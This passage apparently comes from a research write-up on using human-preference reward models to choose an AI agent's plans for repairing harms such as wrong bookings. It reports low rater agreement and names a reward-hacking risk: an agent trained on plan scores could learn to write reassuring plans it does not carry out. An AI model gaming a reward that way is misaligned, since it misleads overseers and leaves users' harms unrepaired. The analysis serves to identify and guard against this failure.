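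When two people compared the same pair of plans, they agreed on which was better only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.15). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value. Some care most about speed, for example, and others about being consulted, so a single reward model can't satisfy all of them.

The method also assumes that something else has detected the harm. An agent that mistakes a wrong booking for a right one would not start the recovery.

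The reward model scores the agent's plan, not its actions. Using the scores to choose among ten plans leaves limited room to exploit this gap. Training an agent on the scores would leave more, and the agent could learn to write reassuring plans that it doesn't carry out. On a simulated desktop, developers could base the reward on whether the files, permissions and messages have been restored correctly, and use the human preferences only to choose between repairs that pass that check.
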